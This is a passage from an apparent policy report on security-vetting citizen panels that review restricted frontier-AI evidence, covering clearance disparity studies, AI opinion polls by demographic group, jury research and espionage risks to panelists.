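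The best evidence on unequal outcomes comes from PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security, which the Navy asked to check whether vetting produced different results by race and sex. *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON’s Personnel Security* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) covers 976,858 people who served in, worked for or contracted with the Navy and Marine Corps between 2017 and 2019. Vetting files do not record race, so the researchers used social security numbers to match them to personnel files that do. As far as they knew, it was the first such study of any federal vetting programme.

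About 420,600 of these people had a case under adjudication during the three years. Adjudicators approved 93.5% of them and refused or revoked clearance for 0.5%. The researchers classed the other 6.0% as neutral, which includes pending and withdrawn cases. The table also shows how many people received a statement of reasons, the letter warning that an agency intends to refuse or revoke a clearance.

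| Group | Cases | Statement of reasons | Neutral result | Refused or revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All personnel* | | | | |
| Black | 56,177 | 1.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 28,799 | 1.3% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 5,288 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| Multiracial | 18,861 | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Hispanic | 42,858 | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| White | 220,898 | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
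| *Service members only* | | | | |
| US citizen at birth | 217,013 | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Not a US citizen at birth | 17,367 | 1.4% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| Born in Asia | 9,553 | 1.2% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| Born in Africa | 2,155 | 1.8% | 6.9% | 0.7% |

None of the differences in refusal rates by race, sex, birthplace or citizenship at birth was statistically significant. The samples of Black, Hispanic and white personnel were large enough to rule out all but small gaps, but the results for smaller groups are less certain. Adjudicators refused service members born in Africa about a third more often than those born in North America, but this came to only 15 people and could be due to chance. They refused three of the 696 cases involving people born in Muslim-majority countries.

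The researchers flagged one exception. Native American women were 21.5% more likely than white women to have a negative outcome, a category that also includes suspensions of access and reports of security incidents. This is weak evidence because the result was significant only under a lenient test, and a study that makes dozens of comparisons will usually turn up one or two such results by chance.

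A panel's organisers should look at the neutral results as well as the refusals. In some neutral results, the agency declined interim access, withdrew eligibility, or found someone ineligible for the most sensitive intelligence. Any of these could leave a panelist without access when the evidence arrived. Others arose because a person had left the job, so they are of little use to organisers. The share of Navy personnel whom a panel would have lost therefore lies between 0.5% and 6.5%, with no sign that it differed by race.

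Age made almost no difference to the results, and neither did being a sailor, a civil servant or a contractor, although these people come to vetting by different routes and at different points in their lives. The process may really be that consistent, or the matched records may have been too noisy to show differences that exist. The report also contains at least one error, in its table of results by sex, where the numbers of women and men whose cases went to adjudication appear to be swapped. The table lists 319,862 women and 100,738 men, but the percentages beside them are correct only if the two numbers are reversed. Correcting this doesn't change the conclusion that women and men fared alike.

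In *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process*, Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues (2022) at RAND, a research organisation, examined which parts of the process could produce unequal results. They described how questions about finances, drugs and crime might count against Black applicants. They also said that investigators and adjudicators might favour people like themselves, notice mainly the evidence that fits a first impression, or judge one person by the average of a group. They called the work exploratory, and when they revised the 2021 original they added warnings that some of its sources were anecdotal. They did not test whether outcomes differed, because that would have meant joining vetting files to hiring records, as the PERSEREC researchers later did for the Navy.

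The two organisations disagree about how blind the process is. Lo and colleagues suggest that standard procedures, legal review and files without racial data may keep the results equal. *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce*, a second RAND report (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023), points out that staff can learn or infer an applicant's race, sex, sexual orientation or neurodivergence from the documents. A surname or a parent's birthplace is often enough. The report also found that training for investigators and adjudicators covers cognitive bias but does not prepare them to deal with people from varied backgrounds.

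RAND's concerns could be justified even if PERSEREC's numbers are right. Nearly half of Black adults have a criminal record, against 27% of white adults, yet the Navy refused clearance to Black and white candidates at the same rate. If adjudicators count records against people at all, the candidates they saw cannot have had the same racial gap in records as the general population. Most likely, recruiters and employers had already screened out many people with records, or those people never applied. Lo and colleagues write that enlistment standards and the clearance guidelines tend to discourage people with drug offences or debts from applying, which could leave mostly clean cases whatever a person's race.

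A lottery has no such earlier stage, so the invitation could reach people who would never have thought of applying for a job that required a clearance, such as a 58-year-old who has a conviction from the 1990s, owes money from a failed restaurant and rings her brother in Karachi every Sunday. The Navy's population also differs from the public in sex, age and citizenship at birth. Three-quarters of it was male, 37% was under 30 and fewer than 8% had reached 60. Only 7.4% of its service members were not citizens at birth, compared with about 18% of American adults. Older people have had more time to accumulate debts, offences and foreign property, but also more time to leave such problems in the past.

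A random draw would therefore probably produce more refusals than the Navy's 0.5% and spread them less evenly across groups. The size of either difference is unknown. Organisers of a panel could find out with little extra work, because they already ask volunteers for their age, sex and background to balance the draw. If they kept those answers and compared them with the vetting results, they could calculate a pass rate for each group. Beaghley and colleagues recommend a similar voluntary survey for ordinary applicants, kept separate from the investigation.

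It is even harder to estimate how often agencies refuse people because they have relatives in China, and no published study appears to give the rate for all applicants. The PERSEREC study recorded where service members were born but had no data on their families, so the American-born son of two Shanghai residents would appear in it as North American. Its figure for Asia also combines China with the Philippines, a US ally, and its list of high-risk countries concerns terrorism rather than espionage. A researcher could count the cases involving China among the contested contractor cases that the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes. But that count would exaggerate how often such candidates fail, because people whom an adjudicator approves straight away never reach a hearing.

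### People who would rather not be investigated

A panel could lose more people because they don't want to be vetted than because they are refused clearance. Everyone in the PERSEREC study had accepted vetting as a condition of a job or a career. An assembly offers a few weeks of public service, and only about one in forty people who received the Swiss organisers' letter ended up in their pool, even though there was no background check. The questionnaire and the investigation will put off some of the remaining volunteers, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

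The formula can include these people if the pass rate covers everyone who starts the process, whether they fail or walk away. Suppose group A is 15% of the volunteers, and adjudicators would approve 95% of group A and 98% of everyone else. If everyone agreed to vetting, group A would make up 14.6% of those approved. If 30% of group A declined vetting, against 10% of everyone else, its share would fall to 11.7%. Nearly all of the loss would come from people who declined, whom an agency's denial statistics would not count.

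Vetting may deter people with criminal records. The Washington Informer reports that questions about criminal history deter some people from applying for jobs and colleges. If the same happens with assemblies, more people with records would drop out than adjudicators would have refused, including some whose offences were too old or too minor to matter. Their families may also be reluctant. Sawyer and Wagner estimate that 113 million adults have an immediate family member who has been to prison or jail, and some of these adults may not want a federal investigator asking about their relatives.

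Immigrant families have a particular reason for caution, because the questionnaire also covers relatives. About half of the 24 million immigrants who are not citizens lack legal status, according to the Immigration Research Initiative, and many of those without it have relatives who are citizens. A woman born in Texas with a clean record might have to tell federal officials about a father who could be deported. The Migration Policy Institute notes that the government has also increased its scrutiny of green-card holders and naturalised citizens since January 2025, so a family that would have filled in the form in 2015 might not do so now.

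Some people would decline for reasons unrelated to crime or migration. Someone who hasn't told his parents that he is gay may not want an investigator to interview them. Lo and colleagues had no data on sexual orientation or gender identity, which they call a critically important limitation of their study. Quotas for age, sex and region would not reveal this kind of loss either.

Whether organisers can see who drops out because of vetting depends on when they tell people about it. If the invitation letter mentions vetting, people who object don't reply, and their absence looks like the self-selection that every assembly has. If the organisers ask for the questionnaire first and explain the vetting afterwards, they can record how many people leave and from which groups. But volunteers who hear about it late may feel misled, and a few would have to withdraw after telling their employers that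 they were going to serve.

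## Would a vetted panel think and decide differently?

Vetting that excludes some immigrants or people in debt will change a panel's decisions only if those people hold different views from their replacements and their absence is enough to sway the group as a whole. Opinion polls offer some evidence on the first condition, and jury research offers some on the second. Nobody appears to have compared a vetted panel with an unvetted one on any question about technology.

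### How much do the groups disagree about AI?

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. That June, the policy group AIPI polled 1,007 likely voters online with questions closer to a panel's task (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). AIPI asked whether companies should have to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, and whether government or the companies should lead on safety standards. The first column of figures in the table comes from the Pew survey and the other two from AIPI.

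| Group | Expect AI's effect on society to be negative | Want required review before release | Want government-led safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 36% | 65% | 61% |
| Women | 43% | 64% | 63% |
| White | 43% | 68% | 67% |
| Black | 35% | 53% | 41% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 59% | 59% |
| Asian | 24% | – | – |
| Lower income | 40% | – | – |
| Middle income | 42% | – | – |
| Upper income | 33% | – | – |

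Women are more worried about AI than men. In the Pew survey, 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 44% of women and 32% of men very concerned about it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), which analysed a May 2024 survey of 1,330 adults, found that sex was the only demographic trait that predicted all four of its measures of opinion, even after controlling for experience with AI tools and trust in science. The difference was small, about a quarter to a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

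The difference between men and women disappears when people are asked what to do about AI. Men and women in the AIPI poll wanted required review at almost the same rate, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found no significant link between gender and support for regulating AI among 14,239 people in seven countries. CBS News (2026) found that 65% of each sex expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Men are much more likely than women to have a criminal record, so vetting could tilt a panel towards women, but a quota for sex would correct that.

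Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in the Pew survey more likely to expect AI to help them personally than to harm them (41% against 20%), and the pattern held after the researchers controlled for sex, age, income and education. The survey's Asian sample included only English speakers. Black and Hispanic adults were slightly less pessimistic than white adults about AI's effect on society, though the margins of error for those two groups are four to five points. Palm and colleagues found that being white made no difference to opinion. Majorities of all four groups in the Pew survey thought AI was moving too fast.

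The widest gap in the table is between Black and white likely voters on who should set safety standards. Party doesn't explain it, since 67% of Democrats wanted the government to lead. But AIPI reached only 185 Black voters, so the margin of error on their answers is at least seven points. For the 55 Hispanic respondents, it is at least 13 points. AIPI also recruited people through web panels rather than at random.

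If these figures are roughly right, vetting that removed more Black, Hispanic and Asian people than white people would leave a panel slightly more worried about AI and slightly more in favor of government review. That might surprise critics who fear that vetting would produce a panel friendly to the industry.

Poorer people are more pessimistic about AI, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating it rises with income and education. A panel without people in serious debt might therefore be both more hopeful about AI and more willing to regulate it. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs with everyone else. This elite group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation and a stronger preference for government authority over company authority.

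No published poll seems to divide Americans' views of AI by whether they were born abroad. Pew could do so for its Hispanic and Asian respondents, whose birthplace it uses to weight its results. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents in China and India had the weakest preference for safety over innovation, but emigrants from those countries may think differently. No survey on AI appears to have asked about respondents' criminal records either. People whom a court has scored with risk-assessment software may well have firm opinions on AI, though perhaps more about its use by courts and police than about frontier models.

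Vetting may also remove people who distrust the government, since they have the most reason to refuse vetting. Their absence might matter little to a panel's views on whether to regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government did not predict support for regulation, and in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. But a panel that reads restricted evidence also has to decide whether to believe the agency that supplies it. In the hospital software example, someone has to ask whether the testers tried hard enough to get round the safeguard. People who distrust officials are more likely to ask, but none of these polls measures how likely people are to question officials' evidence.

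### How many votes would change

The estimated effect of vetting on a vote is the number of seats a group loses multiplied by the gap in opinion between that group and the people who replace it. Black and white voters differ by 26 points on government-led standards, so if vetting moved two seats in 100 from Black to white members, the panel would gain about half a vote for such standards. Even a loss of six seats, as in the deliberately extreme example of groups A and B, would change the total by fewer than two votes.

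A shift of half a vote can still matter when a panel is close to its threshold. Suppose that 65% of the public would back a proposal and a panel of 100 needs a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes. If members voted as they would have answered a poll, the proposal would pass in about 38% of random draws. Losing one vote on average would lower that to about 30%, and gaining one would raise it to about 46%. If 80% of the public backed the proposal, the same shifts would make almost no difference.

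These calculations treat members as separate voters, so they leave out the possibility that a missing member would have changed other people's minds. The best evidence on that comes from juries.

### What happens when some jurors are missing

In American death-penalty trials, a judge may exclude prospective jurors whose opposition to execution would substantially impair their ability to follow the law, a practice known as death qualification. In 1984 Robert Fitzgerald and Phoebe Ellsworth published a survey of 811 people eligible for jury service in Alameda County, California. About 17% would have been excluded under the rules of the time, including about a quarter of Black respondents, a sixth of white respondents, 21% of women and 13% of men. The remaining respondents were more sympathetic to the prosecution in general, not only on the death penalty.

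Ellsworth, Claudia Cowan and William Thompson then showed 288 Californians a two-and-a-half-hour film of a murder trial and asked for a verdict. On the first ballot, 78% of those eligible for a capital jury voted to convict of murder or manslaughter, compared with 53% of those a judge would have excluded. The excluded group had only 30 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers also formed some juries entirely of eligible people and others with two to four excluded people. Members of the mixed juries remembered the evidence better and were more critical of the witnesses.

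The Supreme Court doubted these studies and upheld the practice in 1986, but the studies are still the closest match to the worry about vetting, because courts excluded people for a reason that correlated with their views. The match is imperfect because judges exclude capital jurors for an opinion about the punishment they may have to impose, whereas adjudicators look at debts, relatives and past offences and have no guideline on AI. The comparison would be much closer if adjudicators used the guidelines on allegiance and outside activities to remove people who campaign on AI.

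In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Samuel Sommers assembled 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. Some were all white, and others had four white and two Black members. All watched the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault and then deliberated. The mixed juries deliberated for about 50 minutes, compared with about 38 for the all-white ones. They also discussed more facts of the case (roughly 30 against 26) and made fewer factual mistakes (about four against seven). White members of the mixed juries accounted for part of the improvement. They cited more facts and made fewer errors than members of all-white juries, and they were less inclined to convict even before deliberating.

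Some of that result probably depended on the case. When the defendant is Black, white jurors have a reason to watch themselves in front of Black jurors that a panel reviewing a software test report wouldn't have. The gain in accuracy could carry over to AI panels more easily, since any group may prepare better when it expects disagreement. But Sommers compared juries that had some Black members with juries that had none, and vetting would rarely remove every member of a racial group from a panel of 100.

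A vetted panel could think and decide differently at individual tables, because assemblies usually talk in small groups and vetting could leave more of those groups without anyone from a given minority. If a panel of 100 had 15 members from one minority, about 26% of randomly seated tables of eight would have none of them. If vetting reduced the 15 to 14, a realistic loss, the figure would be 29%. In the extreme example, where only nine remained, it would be 46%. Organisers can avoid most of this by choosing who sits where.

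Evidence from real trials is consistent with the experiment. Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson (2012) studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. The people summoned for jury duty varied from day to day more or less by chance, so only some defendants faced a jury pool with Black members. When the pool was all white, juries convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white ones. When the pool had at least one Black member, the rates were 71% and 73%.

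This is strong evidence that the makeup of the jury pool can change decisions about people. The juries had only six members and had to be unanimous, so one person could have a large influence on the verdict. Each member of a 100-person panel that votes by majority would have less influence, and the panel would be judging an AI model, which has no race for members to share. The nearest equivalent would be a decision about whose risk counts, such as whether to accept a higher chance of attacks on small rural hospitals in return for faster release.

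The same three economists later found that political opinion affected verdicts in Sweden, where parties appoint lay judges who sit beside a professional judge. The court in Gothenburg assigned lay judges to cases at random. It convicted defendants with Arabic-sounding names more often when a lay judge came from the nationalist Sweden Democrats, and it convicted more often in cases with a female victim when one came from the Left Party. Those courts also had few members, but the study shows that a person's politics, like their race, can change the result.

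James Binnall, a law professor who has a felony conviction himself, is the main researcher on criminal records. Most American states restrict jury service for people with felony convictions, largely on the theory that they would side with defendants. Binnall tested this in 2014 by giving a standard questionnaire on legal attitudes to people with felony convictions, eligible jurors and law students. The people with convictions favoured the defence more than the eligible jurors did, but many were neutral or favoured the prosecution, and as a group they resembled the law students. In a later mock-jury experiment, he found no sign that including people with convictions made deliberation worse, and they participated at least as actively as the other jurors.

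That experiment was small, but people with convictions should differ most from others on criminal trials. If their views overlap so much with other people's even there, there is little reason to expect them to vote as a bloc on frontier AI. Binnall's results weaken both the case for excluding them as unreliable and the claim that excluding them would swing a panel's vote. However, a panel that excludes them can't claim to be open to everyone.

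### Does discussion even out the differences?

People who expect vetting to do little harm can argue that assemblies are meant to let members change their minds. In September 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought about 500 registered voters to Texas for America in One Room, a long weekend of briefings and small-group discussion. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply, while a comparison group that stayed at home changed much less. Fishkin invented this form of deliberation, so he has a stake in its success, but the comparison group makes the result hard to dismiss.

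There is some reason to expect the same on AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, ideology did not affect people's choices between regulatory designs. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. A briefing can change those beliefs, so panel members who have all read the same test results may disagree less about the danger than people who have read different newspapers.

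Evidence from juries is less reassuring. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reported in *The American Jury* (1966) that the side with a majority on the first ballot won about nine times in ten. If panels behave the same way, discussion would mostly confirm whichever view began ahead, and a panel's initial make-up would matter a good deal in close cases. Initial majorities may matter less in assemblies, whose members usually spend days learning before they vote. Fishkin's event measured differences between parties, not between people with and without family abroad. It also can't show whether the remaining members would think of questions that only the excluded members would have asked.

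### Vetting as a way to remove critics

Ordinary adjudication mostly removes people without regard to their views on AI, but a government or company could deliberately use vetting to exclude people it expected to be difficult. The agency that runs the checks may want a model released, or may have written the tests the panel is about to question. The guidelines on allegiance and outside activities already give it grounds to refuse some campaigners. A company that shares trade secrets could ask for a similar veto. The company would have good reason to exclude a rival's employee, but might use the same power against someone who had sued it.

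The best-known American example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, an adviser on nuclear weapons who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance in 1954, one day before it was due to expire. The charges covered his past Communist associations and his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against him, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed the majority. In 2022 the energy secretary vacated the decision and called the process flawed.

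In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of 49 former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia was behind the release of Hunter Biden's emails. The 13 guidelines were already public, but they did not prevent the order. British officials have also checked some jurors for their political sympathies.

These officials and scientists were all prominent, and their opinions were on record. Most people drawn by lot have never published anything about AI, so a hostile vetter would first have to find out what they thought. Investigators may read public social media posts, which would reveal campaigners' views more than anyone else's.

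Vetting could also affect the panelists who pass. A member who works for a defence contractor needs a clearance to keep her job, and she knows that officials can reopen her file while she is questioning their tests. Anyone who signs the agreement for the most sensitive intelligence must let the government review what they later write on the subject. Nobody seems to have measured whether these pressures make panelists timid. Jon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after the press revealed mass surveillance in June 2013, which suggests that people hold back when they think officials are watching. But reading an encyclopaedia alone is very different from arguing in a panel whose members have been told to be critical. A secret ballot would protect a nervous member's vote, but not what she says in discussion.

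### How well independent vetters would limit this

The usual reply is that a body with no stake in the release should do the vetting, under published criteria, and give reasons for each refusal. Replacing removed members by lot also helps, because the vetter cannot choose the replacements. If 65 of 100 members lean against a release and a biased vetter removes ten of them, six or seven of the ten replacements would probably lean the same way. That would leave 61 or 62 against, a change of three or four votes.

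That is much less than the agency could achieve by hand-picking members, but it could be enough under a two-thirds rule. The refusal rate would not look unusual from outside, since the CIA has reported refusing nearly as large a share of its applicants. Published totals would not reveal the bias, so someone outside the agency would have to read the files, including the classified reasons, and have the power to put a person back on the panel before it voted.

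Published criteria are a weaker protection than independent vetters. The American guidelines are public and detailed, but adjudicators can still read "outside activities" broadly or narrowly. A panel's criteria could be tighter, stating that lawful campaigning, membership of an advocacy group and public criticism of an AI company or agency can never count against anyone. An adjudicator who wanted to remove a critic would then need another pretext, which would be easier to find for critics with debts or relatives abroad. Even a vetter who cared only about opinions would therefore tend to remove people from the groups that ordinary vetting already affects.

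Removing even a few critics takes away their votes and may also make the other members less careful. In the capital-jury experiment, members who differed from the majority seem to have made the others look harder at the witnesses. A panel with no committed sceptic might reach the same vote after a worse discussion, a difference that could not be seen in the vote count.

### Would the public trust a vetted panel more?

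Some people might accept a decision more readily if they knew that nobody on the panel was working for a foreign government or a company, but no study appears to have tested this. Using survey data from Northern Ireland, James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien (2020) found that people who saw an assembly's members as like themselves considered it more legitimate. People who know they would fail vetting could see the members of a vetted panel as less like themselves.

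Who does the vetting would probably matter too. In the AIPI poll, 62% of likely voters preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones, so a panel vetted by companies would start at a disadvantage. Black voters were evenly divided, 41% to 40%. Gallup reports that most Americans have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI.

Trust in the government is not much higher. In the Pew survey, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively. Confidence depends heavily on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. Over a panel's two-year term, suspicion of its vetting could shift from one party to the other.

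Lundgren and Tallberg's survey method could cheaply test how vetting affects which panels people prefer. They showed people pairs of imaginary regulatory schemes whose features varied at random, asked which they preferred, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. A similar survey could describe panels that differed only in whether members had passed a background check and who had carried it out.

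## Would spies target panelists, and would vetting stop them?

People who want to vet a panel fear that its secrets will get out, which could happen in three ways. A foreign government or rival company could already have an agent among the public who wins a seat in the draw. It could instead wait until the panel has met and then bribe, trick or threaten an honest member. Or a member could reveal something by accident, perhaps by telling her husband what she heard that day. A lottery protects well against planted agents, and vetting mostly screens for people vulnerable to bribes or pressure, but neither does much to prevent carelessness.

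### Who would want the secrets

In the hospital software example, a foreign intelligence service could learn from the test results where American hospitals are vulnerable and how close American laboratories are to automating such attacks. A criminal gang could use them for extortion. A competitor would care more about what an unreleased model can do, and a stock trader would pay to know how the panel was going to vote. The developer might also like to know which members were wavering, so it could aim its arguments at them.

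Much of this information would lose its value within weeks. An attacker can't use a vulnerability that the developer has fixed, and anyone can try the model after its release. Intelligence services sometimes spend years getting an agent into a job, but few would do so for a document that will be out of date in a month. The government's testing methods would stay sensitive for longer, because officials would probably use them again on the next model.

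A spy could also target people outside the panel. Roughly 100 organisations have early access to new models. If ten people at each saw the test results, about 1,000 people would know them before a panel of 100 did.

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by an insider. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, took thousands of pages of the company's confidential AI material. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that he wanted the documents, which concerned AI chips, to build a startup in China. On 1 September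 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to repay nearly $190,000, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. American companies have also accused people who left for domestic rivals of stealing secrets. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI.

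The clearance rules would have kept Ding off a panel because he was not a US citizen, but he was after engineering documents that a panel would have no reason to see. Vetting panelists also does nothing about people in his position. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report on protecting AI developers, lists wider access to the government's vetting programmes among several voluntary measures that developers could adopt. It rates the voluntary approach as a whole as the least secure of its four options, well below enforceable standards backed by inspections. If the engineers who can copy a whole model have not gone through federal vetting, strict vetting of a panel would protect only the smaller part of what a spy might want.

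### Planting an agent before the draw

Cuba's most successful American agents, Ana Montes and Walter Kendall Myers, got their access by applying for jobs, and vetting stopped neither of them. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for PERSEREC, Herbig (2017) describes how a fellow student recruited Montes for Cuban intelligence in the mid-1980s. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, became its top official on Cuba and spied for 17 years. A Cuban officer told Myers to look for work in Washington that would give him access to secrets. He joined the State Department, obtained a Top Secret clearance and spied with his wife for three decades.

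A lottery would almost certainly have stopped both, because nobody can apply for a seat. Suppose 1,000 foreign agents live among 250 million American adults. If the government drew panels of 100 directly from all adults and everyone selected served, there would be an average of one agent in every 2,500 panels.

Real assemblies let people decline, and this helps the agents. Suppose the government invites 100,000 people and 3% of the public accept, but an invited agent always accepts. On average 0.4 agents receive a letter. The pool has about 3,000 people for 100 seats, so each of them has a one in thirty chance of a seat, and the expected number of agents on the panel rises to about 0.013, or one in every 75 panels. The general formula is:

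expected agents on the panel = seats × (agents ÷ adults) ÷ share of the public that accepts

The number of letters doesn't matter as long as enough people accept to fill the seats. The acceptance rate matters a good deal, and vetting could reduce it. If the prospect of a background check cut acceptance from 3% to 1%, while agents kept accepting, the expected number of agents on the panel would triple to 0.04. If the checks then removed 70% of the agents and 10% of everyone else, that number would fall back to about 0.013, the same as with no vetting. Vetting could therefore do little more against planted agents than offset the effect of deterring honest volunteers.

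The assumption of 1,000 agents is a guess, and probably a high one. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) identified 1,485 spies who targeted the US government or private organisations on American soil between 1990 and 2019, about 50 a year. Many spies are never caught, but even if there were 10,000 agents among the public, only about one panel in eight would include one.

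Most of this protection disappears if people can volunteer without an invitation. Suppose 3,000 ordinary people sign up for a panel on frontier AI, and 50 of the 1,000 agents do too. A fair draw of 100 from those volunteers would seat between one and two agents on average, more than a hundred times as many as a draw from invited people. Some existing consultations on AI recruit openly because it is cheap and fast, which is fine for a panel that reads only public material.

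The protection also depends on nobody rigging the draw. An official or contractor who could alter the list would be more useful to a spy than any panelist. Quotas weaken the lottery slightly when they rely on what volunteers say about themselves. Organisers can check age and address but not political leaning, so someone who claimed a leaning that few volunteers shared would have a better chance of being selected.

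### How Americans have come to spy

An honest panelist who changes sides after the draw is a more realistic danger than a planted agent. The best evidence on how this happens comes from PERSEREC's database of 209 Americans who began espionage or a closely related offence between 1947 and 2015. The related offences include leaking to the press, breaking export controls, stealing trade secrets for a foreign power and working for a foreign government without registering. Researchers compiled the database from public sources and had to infer motives, sometimes from what offenders said after their arrest. It contains only people whom the authorities discovered. Herbig groups them by the period in which they began.

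| | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held a clearance at the start | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Volunteered without a recruiter | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Naturalised citizens | 15 | 12 | 23 |
| Had relatives abroad | 36 | 18 | 31 |
| *Main motive* | | | |
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Resentment, usually over a job | 12 | 5 | 10 |
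| Pleasing another person | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Two-thirds of the 209 people in the database held a clearance when they began spying, so vetting had already approved them. This share doesn't show how often vetting fails, because people with clearances have far more to steal and the database can't include would-be spies whom an adjudicator turned away. Known offenders are also few compared with the roughly four million Americans who hold clearances. There were 37 in 26 years, or one or two a year.

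Since 1990, money has been the main motive for 37% of these offenders, and it played some part for 37 of the 67. Of the 50 whose payments are known, 34 received nothing, often because the FBI caught them first, and none made a million dollars. A clearance check can find debts, and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, said he began spying to pay off his. But Herbig points out that Ames later also said he had wanted the money because it proved he was not a failure, a motive that a credit report would not reveal.

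Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, have become nearly as common as money as a motive for spying. Naturalised citizens were 23 of the 67 most recent offenders, or about a third, though they make up only 9% or 10% of American adults. This is partly because the database includes people whom foreign governments recruited to watch immigrant communities. Yet 23 known offenders in 26 years is fewer than one for every million of today's naturalised citizens. Herbig also warns against blaming them for the whole rise in divided loyalties, since 13 of the 30 people who had that motive to any degree were born in the United States. Myers, a great-grandson of Alexander Graham Bell who began spying earlier, in 1978, worked for Cuba because he admired its revolution.

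More than half of the recent offenders volunteered. Even if a panel's organisers stopped every stranger from approaching its members, a member could still decide to call an embassy. Resentment would probably be a weaker motive on a panel than in an office, since members would have no bosses or missed promotions. But a member who lost a vote on a model she thought would kill people might feel justified in going to the press, or even obliged to, and her credit history would not predict this.

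Personal relationships matter a lot in these cases. Of the 27 recent offenders who were recruited, 11 were recruited by friends or relatives. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, gave documents to Tai-Shen Kuo, a businessman who paid for his trips to Las Vegas and offered him a share in a consulting firm. Bergersen believed the documents were going to Taiwan, an American partner, but Kuo was sending them to China. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii, shared secrets with a 27-year-old Chinese student with whom he was having an affair. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, so he changed her name on the form to make her sound like a man.

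Both men had passed their checks before they met the person who used them. A panel's vetting would be more recent. An official who clears someone in March for an assembly in June has to predict three months of behaviour, whereas an employer may have to predict twenty years. More than half of the recent offenders were 40 or older when they started, and many had held clearances for years. Vetting might therefore work better for a panel than it has for the civil service.

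But a panelist keeps her knowledge after her term ends. Of the 62 people who spied without a current clearance, ten relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see, and two others had kept documents. Since 2015, some people have spied while they had access and others afterwards. *DOJ Cracking Down on CCP Espionage*, an article in the opinion magazine The American Spectator, reports that Army intelligence analyst Korbein Schultz received seven years in prison for conspiring to pass military information to someone he believed was linked to the Chinese government. Schmidt, a soldier from an Army intelligence battalion, offered secrets to China after he left the service. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance when he posted hundreds of classified documents for his online friends, apparently to impress them.

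### Pressure through relatives abroad

In the American cases, coercion was the main motive for five people who began spying before 1980 and for nobody since. Herbig says it declined because the Soviet bloc could no longer threaten relatives behind the Iron Curtain after the Berlin Wall fell, and because blackmail over homosexuality lost its force as Americans became more accepting of it.

Governments still threaten relatives for other purposes. In June 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to force a former official living in New Jersey to return to China. The organisers had flown the official's elderly father to the United States to warn his son what would happen to the family if he refused. Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur journalist at the American-funded Radio Free Asia, told a congressional commission in 2018 that the Chinese authorities had detained more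 than twenty of her relatives because of her work.

Neither case was about secrets, and there is little public evidence that a foreign government has recently used relatives to turn an American into a spy. Such cases would be hard to find, though, since someone protecting a parent has good reason to keep quiet. China has shown that it can put pressure on people through their relatives, and a panelist who rings her sister in Shanghai every week would be easy to threaten. But excluding her would penalise her heavily for a crime that somebody else might commit. Organisers could reduce the danger in other ways, such as keeping members' names secret until the panel has finished.

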